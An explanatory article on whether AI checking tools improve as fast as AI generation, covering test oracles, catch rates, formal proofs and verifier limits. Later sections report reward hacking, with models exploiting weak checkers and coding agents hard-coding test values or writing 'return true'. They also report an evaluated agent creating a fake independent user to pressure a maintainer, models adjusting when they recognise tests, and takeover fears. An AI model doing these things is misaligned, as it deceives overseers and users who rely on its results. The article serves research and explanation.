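# Whether AI checking tools improve as fast as AI generation

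## What it means for checking to keep pace with generation

In artificial intelligence, *generation* means producing a piece of work, such as an answer, a program, a proof or a document. *Verification*, or checking, means deciding whether the work is correct or does what somebody wanted. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do both. A programmer can have one model write code and then have the same model, or another, test and review it. Both abilities have improved quickly, but researchers disagree about whether they improve at the same rate, partly because they use "keep pace" to mean different things.

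### One function and the ways to check it

Suppose a programmer asks a model to write a function that returns true when a year is a leap year. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses this function, `isLeapYear`, as its running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. If the model's code checks only for divisibility by 4, it still gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, and a programmer who tries it on a few family members' birth years won't notice the error.

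The most common check is a test, which runs the function on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Tests on 2023, 2024 and 2000 pass. A test on 1900 exposes the fault, but somebody has to think to try it.

A proof covers every year, including those nobody thought of. The programmer or a model first states in a formal language that, for every year *y*, `isLeapYear(y)` is true exactly when *y* is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or is divisible by 400. Someone then writes a proof that the code satisfies this statement, and a small trusted program checks each step. The faulty version cannot be proved correct because it gives the wrong answer for 1900.

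A person or another model can also read the code, which reveals some faults that running the program does not. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), who built software with AI help, described several faults that remained even though the program worked when demonstrated: out-of-date packages, a new mismatch in the data passed between the server and the user interface, and a repair that silently disabled validation of users' input. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code found these faults. These are self-reports, but they are plausible because a demonstration tests only the features the demonstrator happens to use.

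All of these checks need a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Testers call the part of a test that supplies the correct output the *oracle*. In the notation of *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), Oracle<sub>R</sub>(*t*) is the result that a test *t* should give on version *R* of a program. An oracle for leap years is easy to write because anyone can look up the rule. For most real programs, nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem and use partial oracles instead. They might assert that any year the function reports as a leap year must divide by 4, or run the function twice on the same year and require the same result. Mughal and Bilal offer both as examples, and the faulty function passes both. Comparing its output with that of an independently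 written calendar library would expose the fault.

That library serves as *ground truth*, a source of the right answer that does not depend on the system being checked. This independence is essential because if the model that left out the century rule also writes the tests, it may well record "true" as the expected answer for 1900, and the test will pass. Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle should be trusted no more than the source its verdict rests on, but their argument is conceptual and they did not measure error rates.

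A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do, in ordinary or formal language. The leap-year rule is a better specification than the programmer's original sentence, but even the full rule can miss what somebody wanted. For example, a historian cataloguing English parish registers needs 1700 to be a leap year, because England used the Julian calendar until 1752. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between an informal request and a program's exact behaviour the "intent gap". Two people can also want different things from the same program, which is why *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* rejects the common assumption that a system has one true oracle. Just over half of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review describe oracles that reach a verdict without a specification. These oracles can check undocumented code,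 but anyone who disputes a verdict has less to refer to.

### Catch rates, false alarms and escaped faults

The *catch rate* of a check is the share of faulty pieces of work that it flags. The software industry has long used a similar measure for individual faults. The *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* from ASTQB, an American testing-qualifications board, defines "defect detection percentage" as the number of faults a testing stage finds, divided by that number plus the number found later by anyone. In an example from *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011), a team finds 90 defects before release and customers report 10 more in the next 90 days, so the rate is 90%.

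The calculated rate depends heavily on what customers notice. If another 20 defects remain undiscovered in the program, the true rate is 90 out of 120, or 75%. A shorter waiting period also inflates the rate, because customers have less time to find defects. Jones points out that an industry benchmarking group that waits only 30 days gets higher figures than his own.

A check could also catch every fault by flagging everything, so its catch rate means little without a count of its *false alarms*, the pieces of correct work it flags as faulty. Commercial tools differ in how they balance catching faults against avoiding false alarms. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites one benchmark in which the AI review tool Greptile caught about 82% of bugs and its competitor CodeRabbit caught 44%, but Greptile raised more false alarms.

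An *escaped fault* is one that passes every check and reaches use. Teams usually stack several checks, and modest ones add up. Jones works through a project with four stages of testing that remove 38%, 40%, 35% and 42% of the defects that reach them. Multiplying what each stage lets through, 0.62 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.58, leaves about 14% of the defects, for a combined catch rate of 86%. (Jones's own total, with an allowance for repairs that introduce new defects, is 85%.)

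The multiplication holds only if each stage is as good at catching faults that the previous stage missed as it is at catching new ones. If four reviewers all believe that 1900 was a leap year, they are no better than one at catching that mistake. Osmani has the same worry about having one model write the code, another review it and a third judge the result, especially when all three come from the same family.

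### Three meanings of keeping pace

Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about code review at OpenAI, set the goal that people's ability to verify code should grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Falling short leads into what the talk called the "oh no zone", where people lack reliable control. In a written post of the same name, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) put the weight on volume: models turn out more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Ability and volume are different quantities, and cost is another. "Keeps pace" therefore runs together three questions:

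- Does the catch rate rise on the faults that the newest models themselves make?
- Do escaped faults fall, both per change and in total?
- Does checking take a smaller or a larger share of the cost of the work?

One formula connects the catch rate to the escaped faults. Take a *change* to be one proposed edit to a program, and count each faulty change once:

**escaped faults = changes × share faulty × (1 − catch rate)**

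Software engineers compared defects introduced with defects caught long before language models. Using data from more than 13,000 projects, Jones estimated that American software averaged 5 defects per function point, a unit of software size, around 2011. Teams removed 85% of them before delivery, leaving 0.75 per function point.

The table below applies the formula to an invented team that switches to a newer model and improves its checks.

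| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share faulty | 20% | 8% |
| Faulty changes | 200 | 400 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 80% |
| Escaped faults | 60 | 80 |
| Escaped faults per change | 6% | 1.6% |

The total number of escaped faults rose by a third, even though the newer model makes fewer mistakes per change, the checks catch a larger share of them, and each change is almost four times less likely to carry a fault into use. The number of changes grew fivefold, while the share of changes with faults fell to 0.4 of its old value and the share of faults missed fell to two thirds of its old value, and 5 × 0.4 × 0.67 is about 1.33. To hold the total at 60, the team would have needed to catch 85% of faults. Real teams that adopt AI also write much more code.

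Whether this team is better off depends on who is asking. The 1.6% is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to accept a single change, but anyone who runs the whole system, or has to defend it against an attacker who needs only one vulnerability, should look at the total of 80. The formula also counts a misspelt label the same as a security flaw, so the total could fall even as the number of seriously damaging faults rises.

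The catch rate can also fall while fewer faults escape. If 150 of the older model's 200 faulty changes have obvious faults, of which the checks catch 90%, and the other 50 have subtle faults, of which they catch 10%, the overall catch rate is the 70% in the table. If a newer model wrote the same 1,000 changes without the obvious faults, the same checks would catch 5 of the 50 faulty changes that remained. The catch rate would fall from 70% to 10%, while the number of escaped faults would fall from 60 to 45. Testing the checks on a fixed collection of old mistakes would show neither change, so the question about catch rates has to concern the newest models' own faults.

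The number of false alarms also matters. Suppose the checks in the table wrongly flag 10% of correct changes from each model. With the older model, they raise 80 false alarms and catch 140 faulty changes. With the newer one, they catch 320 faulty changes but raise 460 false alarms, because 4,600 changes are correct. Most warnings are now false, although the false alarm rate has not changed, and reviewers may reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

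Human review used to keep pace without anyone planning for it because, as Osmani observes, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Models have removed that advantage. One engineer interviewed in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-assisted implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it, which would make review 75% to 80% of the combined time.

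*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes tracking this with a "Verification Tax", the cost of automated test runs, review, security analysis and rework divided by the cost of generation. This ratio can rise even when checking gets cheaper. If the cost of generating a change falls from $100 to $10 while the cost of checking it falls from $100 to $50, the tax rises from 1 to 5. A team can also lower its tax by skipping tests or approving changes unread. Bhati therefore proposes comparing costs at a fixed level of reliability. That also requires a record of escaped faults, for which the paper suggests the rate at which AI-assisted changes lead to a reversal, an incident, a security finding or a defect after release.

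### Why the answer matters for AI risk

The faults described so far have been accidents, but researchers who study AI risk also worry about a useful system whose goals differ from those of its users. Where checking lags, good work and work that only looks good earn the same approval, in training and afterwards, and people may deploy such a system because it appears to work well. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a November 2026 lecture that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended (reported in Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A milder form of the problem has already appeared in ordinary use. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who had been giving Anthropic's models long and difficult tasks, wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems seemed to be getting better at making work look good faster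 than at making it good, above all where checking is hard. He did not read this as deliberate sabotage and gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year, but he expected something similar to persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree. The fear is that more capable models, trained in the same way, would pursue apparent success over longer periods, tamper with the evidence people use to judge them, and eventually take control. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models from human feedback, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (interview summarised in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

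## The view that better models make checking better at the same rate

### Many answers are easier to check than to find

The oldest argument that checking can keep up with generation is that checking is easier. Solving a Sudoku means filling a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box holds each digit from 1 to 9, which may involve trying and abandoning many digits. Checking a finished grid only requires looking at 27 rows, columns and boxes and comparing the grid with the printed clues. This advantage grows with the size of the grid. A 25×25 grid has only 75 rows, columns and boxes to check, while the worst-case time for known solving methods grows exponentially. Prime numbers are a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product alone is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, as Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation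 / verification costs*.

Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence, such as a completed grid, that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers can be checked quickly but no method can find them quickly.

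In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied the idea to language models and called verification "a simpler task than generation in general". They trained one model to write solutions to school arithmetic problems and a second, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest. This let a small model slightly outperform one about 30 times its size that answered in a single attempt. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models were more accurate at judging the steps of their own mathematical solutions than at writing them.

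In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described a plan that relies on evaluation being easier than generation. AI systems would do research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, and people would evaluate the results with help from other AI systems. If evaluation is easier, people with an assistant as capable as the system under review have the advantage, and they keep it as both systems improve.

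Leike cites NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as part of his evidence. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

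The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that people can also make checking easier by preparing for it. Checking an answer in a mathematics competition is trivial with an answer key, and a good set of tests makes a short program similarly easy to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs a fast and reliable score for each attempt. If so, generation should improve fastest where good checks already exist.

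A check that is good enough for training can still miss faults that matter in use. Wei observes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working, but a layperson clicking through the site would be unlikely to notice a security hole. Wei also gives examples where checking is as hard as generating, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet that a person can propose in one sentence would take researchers years to test.

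### When checking is harder

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth used cases where checking is harder than generating to argue that checking is not easier in general. NP problems don't show that it is, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, for example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

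In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one commenter replied that if it isn't obvious that a program stops, the customer can send it back and ask for one where it is. In the prime number example, someone who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also has to hand over the primes, the check takes a split second again.

The commenter also argued that finding a security hole in a program may be very hard, but confirming one that someone else has found is usually easy. In the leap-year example, if a reviewer reports "1900", the programmer only has to run the function on that year and look up the right answer. But no single year can show that the function has no faults. Another participant objected on these grounds that a team could keep finding and fixing problems without ever having good reason to think that none remained.

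Wentworth answered that checking seems easy in everyday life because people tolerate missed mistakes. Reviewers can review a paper in a few hours because nobody expects them to find every error. The commenter thought that a meaningful chance of catching bad work was enough to make delegation to AI useful. That seems right for work where a missed fault does little harm and the customer can try again, but much less so where one hidden flaw could give an attacker control of a system. Wentworth later wrote, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), that most of Wentworth's disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI seemed to come from whether verification is generally easy, since that determines whether people can safely delegate.

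The asymmetry argument assumes that whoever produces the work can supply evidence that is quick to check, and that the work does not easily mislead the checker. Leike accepted that deliberately deceptive work could be much harder to evaluate. An AI system could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and an evaluator who did not know of the trick would miss it. Running suspicious code to see what it does would be unsafe, and Leike thought that rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw. Work can also mislead the checker without any intent to deceive. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* pointed out that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them.

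Even where these assumptions hold, the argument is about the relative difficulty of checking and generation, not how fast models improve at each. Models could improve faster at generation even if checking remained easier.

### Writing a check is also generation

A more direct argument about rates is that checks are themselves programs and text. A test is a program, a proof is text in a formal language, and a review is a few paragraphs about someone else's code. A model that gets better at writing programs and arguments should therefore get better at writing checks too.

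*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a programming language in which people can also write machine-checked proofs. Claude then proved a central property of the result, although it was a general-purpose model not specially trained to prove theorems. Kleppmann also observed in *Prediction* (2025) that coding assistants were becoming good at writing proofs about code.

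Reviewing has also benefited. In 2022 Leike cited an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude did most of the team's transcript reading. The team also used one AI agent to try to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model to judge what happened. Leike called this method very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment. The team had made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite concentrating on them for much of 2025.

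Checking will keep pace only if models improve as much at writing checks as they do at writing programs, which isn't guaranteed. A model might become much better at reproducing a familiar kind of function but only slightly better at finding inputs that break it. Tests can also share the code's wrong assumptions, and de Moura prefers proof partly because writing one forces people to make every assumption explicit.

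### A checker that does not have to improve

A proof lets people trust a program without trusting whoever wrote it. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel*, a few thousand lines long, checks each step of the proof. The model that searches for the proof, and any software that helps it, can be arbitrarily complicated because the kernel checks the result. A more capable model may find longer and stranger proofs, but it cannot get a correct kernel to accept a false theorem, whether by mistake or on purpose. The kernel therefore does not have to become more capable as models do.

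A kernel can have bugs, and a capable model might find one. Lean's developers guard against this with several kernels, written independently and in different programming languages, that can check the same proof. If two disagree, at least one has a bug. De Moura also wants the checking software to be open source and independent of the companies that sell the AI, because a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest.

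In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark noted that people could check a program's proof with 300 lines of Python, even if both the program and the proof were too long to read. He compared this kind of checking to confirming that something is a needle after somebody else has found it in a haystack. Tegmark proposes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. People would then use the verified program instead of putting the AI system in charge.

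Tegmark also conjectured that smarter systems could turn a larger share of what they know into verified programs. A cat can't write down any of its skills as code, while a person can write down some. If the conjecture is right, checking would get easier as models became more capable. Tegmark offered no direct evidence for it, and it may not hold for some skills. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could write a formal specification for recognising a friend's face in a crowd.

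Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. Kleppmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. For most software, Kleppmann argues, the bugs cost less than such a proof would. A model can make proofs cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it makes many mistakes, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. Kleppmann would then prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

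De Moura, who started the Lean project and so has a stake in its success, adds that a proof can rule out flaws that no test would reveal. Suppose an AI system rewrites a library that encrypts internet traffic. The new version passes every test, but its running time varies slightly with the secret key, which could let an attacker learn the key. A team that required a proof that the running time didn't depend on the key would discover the problem, because no valid proof could be written.

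A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Claude's theorem about zlib was that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, at every compression level, for files smaller than one gigabyte. A later version of the theorem, shown in a June 2026 talk on Lean, replaced the fixed limit with an adjustable one. A pair of programs that copied the file without compressing it would also satisfy the theorem. Claude's version of zlib also had to pass the library's existing tests, which give some assurance that it handles the zlib format.

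The same talk included a remark by Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." De Moura also used the quotation in slides, adding that updating proofs as the code changes is an unavoidable burden, though the team has kept it manageable.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) describes how engineers write the library in the programming language Rust and use a tool called Aeneas to translate it into Lean. AI agents then write proofs that the code matches a formal version of the published cryptographic standard, while people concentrate on reviewing that formal version and the main properties. The team has completed proofs for its implementations of the ML-KEM and SHA-3 algorithms, and test versions of Windows already use the code.

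Ho's remark shows that proof need not slow down a team of expert programmers. But it included no figures, and Microsoft describes the code as its engineers' work, so Ho was probably not making a comparison with the speed at which a model could generate code. Cryptography is also an unusually favourable case, since public standards already define what each algorithm must do.

The case for proof assumes that somebody can state precisely what a program should do, but most programs have no standard that defines this. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the ideal division of labour. Few people could check the theorem's long proof, but its statement is short, so people can check the statement while Lean checks the proof. Kleppmann expects that writing a specification will usually be far easier than writing a proof by hand. The translation between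 the running program and the formal statement also has to be right. At Microsoft, this involves Aeneas and, for some low-level operations, small models that people have reviewed by hand.

### Checking the same work many times

Because computation is cheap, a team can also keep pace by checking the same work repeatedly, without waiting for a better model. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, advises "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." By this principle, if AI can write a scientific paper in minutes, automated reviewers should check it. Leike similarly suggests having models replicate their most interesting research findings many times.

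The benefit depends on whether the reviews make different mistakes. In the table below, a single review catches 60% of faults in both columns. The middle column assumes the reviews are independent. The right-hand column assumes all the reviewers always miss the same 10% of faults and each review independently catches two thirds of the rest.

| Number of reviews | Faults missed if reviews are independent | Faults missed with a shared blind spot |
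|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10.0% |

One commenter on Leike's essay similarly argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field relying on a few closely related models would lose much of that protection.

Repeated review also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent reviews wrongly flags 10% of correct changes, together they flag 41% of them. This is tolerable if every warning comes with an input that should make the program fail, because a computer can run the program on that input and discard the warning if it doesn't fail. Vague warnings that people have to investigate would use up much of the saving.

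Extra attempts at a solution can also make results worse. When Cobbe and colleagues gave their small verifier more solutions to choose from, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool. A correct proof kernel avoids this problem because it rejects every invalid proof, no matter how many attempts are made.

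## The view that generation pulls ahead because checks need outside truth

A proof kernel can stay the same while models improve because it checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Most work has no such rules. The correctness of a tax return depends on the tax law, and the safety of a drug depends on what happens to patients. On the pessimistic view, a better model writes better programs, tests and reviews but does not supply these facts, so checking falls behind wherever the facts are hard to get. De Moura's case for proof supports the optimists, but he too starts from this worry and expects the gap to widen unless verification grows along with generation.

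### When one model supplies both sides of the comparison

Every check compares the work with something else. If one model supplies both, their agreement shows only that the model is consistent.

Suppose a country lets landlords deduct "repairs to a rented property, up to €1,000 a year" from their taxable income. The tax office applies the limit to each property, but a model writing tax software applies it to each landlord. One landlord spends €900, €1,400 and €300 on repairs to three flats. The right deduction is 900 + 1,000 + 300 = €2,200, but the program returns €1,000. The model then writes a test for this case and, from the same misreading, sets the expected deduction at €1,000. The test passes, and any further tests based on that misreading would pass too.

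This is the oracle problem again. Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven sources of oracles, based on what a person would point to when defending a verdict. The table applies them to the landlord.

| Source of the expected answer | Expected deduction | Does it expose the misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| What the program does now | €1,000 | No |
| The model's own knowledge | €1,000 | No |
| General signs of failure, such as a crash | None | No |
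| An earlier version of the program | Whatever it returned | Only if it was right |
| A separately written program | €2,200 | Yes, unless its authors made the same mistake |
| A written description, such as the tax office's guidance | €2,200 | Yes |
| A person, such as an accountant | €2,200 | Yes, if the person knows the guidance |

The first three sources need nothing from outside, so they are the easiest to use in bulk. A team can also have the model write the program five times and treat the majority result as correct. Mughal and Bilal rank this as the least independent kind of comparison between programs. If all five versions contain the same misreading, they will all return €1,000.

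A stronger model is less likely to misread the rule. It may also remember the tax office's guidance or look it up, but then the right answer comes from the guidance. If the tax office has not decided how to apply the limit, the model cannot settle the question by reasoning about the sentence. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes false claims that are easy to catch, because they conflict with arithmetic, a cited document or a formal specification, from those that take about as much expertise to spot as to avoid.

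Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that a model asked to judge a solution without an answer key tends to solve the problem itself and compare the two. When its own solution is wrong, it may reject correct work, and mistakes of this kind were involved in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Tests are also weaker when they share the mistakes of the code they check. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models generated the tests from faulty code.

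Some researchers have trained models on their own agreement. The model answers each question many times and earns a reward whenever an answer matches its most common one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks in training, reports that this can help on small sets of problems but eventually fails in longer training. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising.

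In one study, supplying correct answers for a carefully chosen 20% of problems prevented the collapse, but supplying them for a random 20% did not. This narrows the pessimists' claim, because although checks need some outside truth, they may not need much if a team chooses well which problems to get answers for.

### Training rewards whatever the check accepts

Wei's verifier's law implies that training works best where a program can score the result, as with mathematics problems that have an answer key or code that has tests. The model writes several answers to each question, the program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. Some of the skill carries over to work that a program can't score. A model that has learned to write clear and confident solutions can also write a clear and confident business strategy, but its training never tested whether the strategy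 would succeed.

Pessimists fear that polish carries over better than correctness. Greenblatt had the impression that models were improving faster at making work look good than at making it good, which fits this fear but is one user's experience. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls fields such as corporate strategy "dangerously easy to fake", because persuasive arguments and good quarterly figures appear years before anyone knows whether the strategy worked.

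Developers have started to score such work automatically by having a model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In a medical experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a weak grader became less reliable as training went on. Among the rubric items it newly credited, the share that did not deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%. A strong grader showed no such trend. Even so, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of prompts, so the rubric itself had left out much of what makes an answer good.

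A model trained against a check can also learn to exploit the check's weaknesses. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, planted weaknesses in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted answers because they contained the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. The model did not exploit a weakness that worked only half the time. In another experiment, the judge had a natural tendency to approve phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

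Coding agents can also pass tests without writing software that works as intended. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. It can compile the Linux operating system, but de Moura says it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy the tests. At the security company StrongDM, where people neither write nor review code, the agents at one point wrote `return true`, which passed the tests but did nothing useful. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, the team then wrote descriptions of how customers would use the software and hid them from the agents. An AI judge estimated how often the software would meet a customer's needs. The hidden descriptions add some outside knowledge, but the judge may share the coding agents' blind spots.

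*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, makes the theoretical case with generative adversarial networks. In these systems, one network produces imitations and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real data. If half of the items are real, the best possible discriminator gives an item *x* these odds of being real:

**odds that *x* is real = p<sub>data</sub>(*x*) ÷ p<sub>g</sub>(*x*)**

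Here p<sub>data</sub> is the probability of *x* among real items and p<sub>g</sub> is its probability among imitations. As the generator gets better at matching the real data, the ratio approaches 1, and even the best discriminator can only guess. This is the goal when generating realistic pictures of faces, but a made-up scientific result that looks exactly like a real one is still false. The paper therefore advises against training a generator on a learned checker that sees only how the output looks. The argument does not apply to a checker that repeats the experiment.

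In a lecture in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field reports that he also described models learning to game their grading. His example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the project's maintainer stood in its way. The agent created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. The maintainer was therefore given a seemingly independent opinion that came from the same source as the request. Christiano also said that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes a good test result weaker evidence of how a system will behave in use.

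### The faults that remain are harder to see

A fixed checker's catch rate can fall as models improve, because the obvious faults tend to disappear first.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by having 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. For a fair comparison, they measured catch rates on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models were more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason from it consistently.

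The share of wrong solutions that got past the checker rose from 32% for the weaker model to 83% for the stronger one. As in the earlier example of obvious and subtle faults, fewer wrong solutions would still get past in total if the stronger model made less than 38% as many mistakes as the weaker one.

In the same experiments, stronger checkers helped only to a point. Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at judging solutions, but on hard mathematics problems their judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Replacing a small checker with GPT-4o also brought little extra benefit when the solutions came from strong models. All of these models are now old. Current ones would probably do much better on the same problems, but they also make different mistakes, so the old catch rates are a poor guide to how well current checkers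 catch current generators' mistakes.

Running the same checker again does little to catch the kinds of errors it tends to miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) adds that a checker may be excellent at catching random errors and still miss many of the errors made by the generator it checks, so the paper recommends measuring the checker on that generator's errors.

### Some truth arrives slowly

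A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. The landlord's tax software might look correct until an inspector examines a return two years later, and a faster model would not make that inspection happen sooner. De Moura recalls that Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review.

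Catalini and colleagues build an economic theory around this difference. In slightly simplified form, they compare two costs for each task:

**cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)**

**cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience**

Ten times as much computing power cuts the first cost to a tenth and leaves the second unchanged. Waiting counts as a cost even if the expert does nothing, because somebody remains responsible for any undiscovered error. Experience lowers the cost because a good expert can sometimes foresee the outcome, but experienced experts charge more. If wages rise faster than experience, hiring a better expert makes each check more expensive.

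The economists use these costs to define a "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people minus the share that people can afford to verify. If AI could do 70% of tasks more cheaply than people, and people could afford to verify 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. Firms still have a reason to use AI for the unverified tasks, especially if somebody else would bear the harm. Catalini and colleagues compare this with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

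They expect the gap to widen for two further reasons. Beginners learn to check work by doing that work themselves, and AI is taking over the tasks they would have started with. Experts produce training data whenever they correct an AI system, which helps automate their own field.

This argument is theoretical rather than measured, and its main conclusion depends on computing power appearing in only one of the two formulas. Catalini and colleagues also consider a version in which AI does the checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. Checking could then become cheaper as quickly as the work itself. They call this apparent gain false confidence, because an AI checker that shares the generator's blind spots makes more work look verified without making it correct. Their case therefore depends partly on the checker and generator sharing mistakes, and is much weaker where the checker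 can consult independent evidence, such as a calendar library or a proof kernel.

The waiting time is harder to dismiss, because researchers can run many drug trials at once but can't observe a drug's ten-year effects after one year. Better models can shorten some waits by building simulations. For example, StrongDM's agents test software against working replicas of services such as Slack and Jira, running thousands of scenarios an hour. The results are only as good as the replicas, and checking a replica's accuracy requires the real service. Catalini and colleagues add that if people could simulate a task perfectly, AI could also learn the task in the simulation, which would speed up generation too.

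### How far weak checks hold back the generator

The main reply to this view is that generation depends on checking. A model trained on automatic checks learns from their results, so poor tests should produce a model that programs poorly. Developers who want a better generator then have to build better checks first.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how good a check has to be for training to succeed. The important quantity is *J*, which in the terms used here is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. A test suite that rejects 70% of wrong programs and 10% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.6. Deciding by coin toss gives a *J* of 0. If *p* is the probability that the model writes a wrong program, their equation for how *p* changes during training is:

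**d*p*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J* ÷ *σ*) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²**

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except *J* and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. Wrong programs become rarer when *J* is above zero, the model learns nothing when *J* is zero, and it gets worse when *J* is below zero. The researchers found the same change in direction at zero when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted scores.

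This supports the reply less than it might seem to, because in the theory a poor check with a *J* above zero slows training but does not lower the model's final accuracy. A generator can therefore become much more accurate than the check that trained it. In an experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained with reversed scores on 40% of questions reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when every score was correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of code models, explains part of this tolerance. Corrupting the scores of a whole group of answers together still leaves a useful signal on average.

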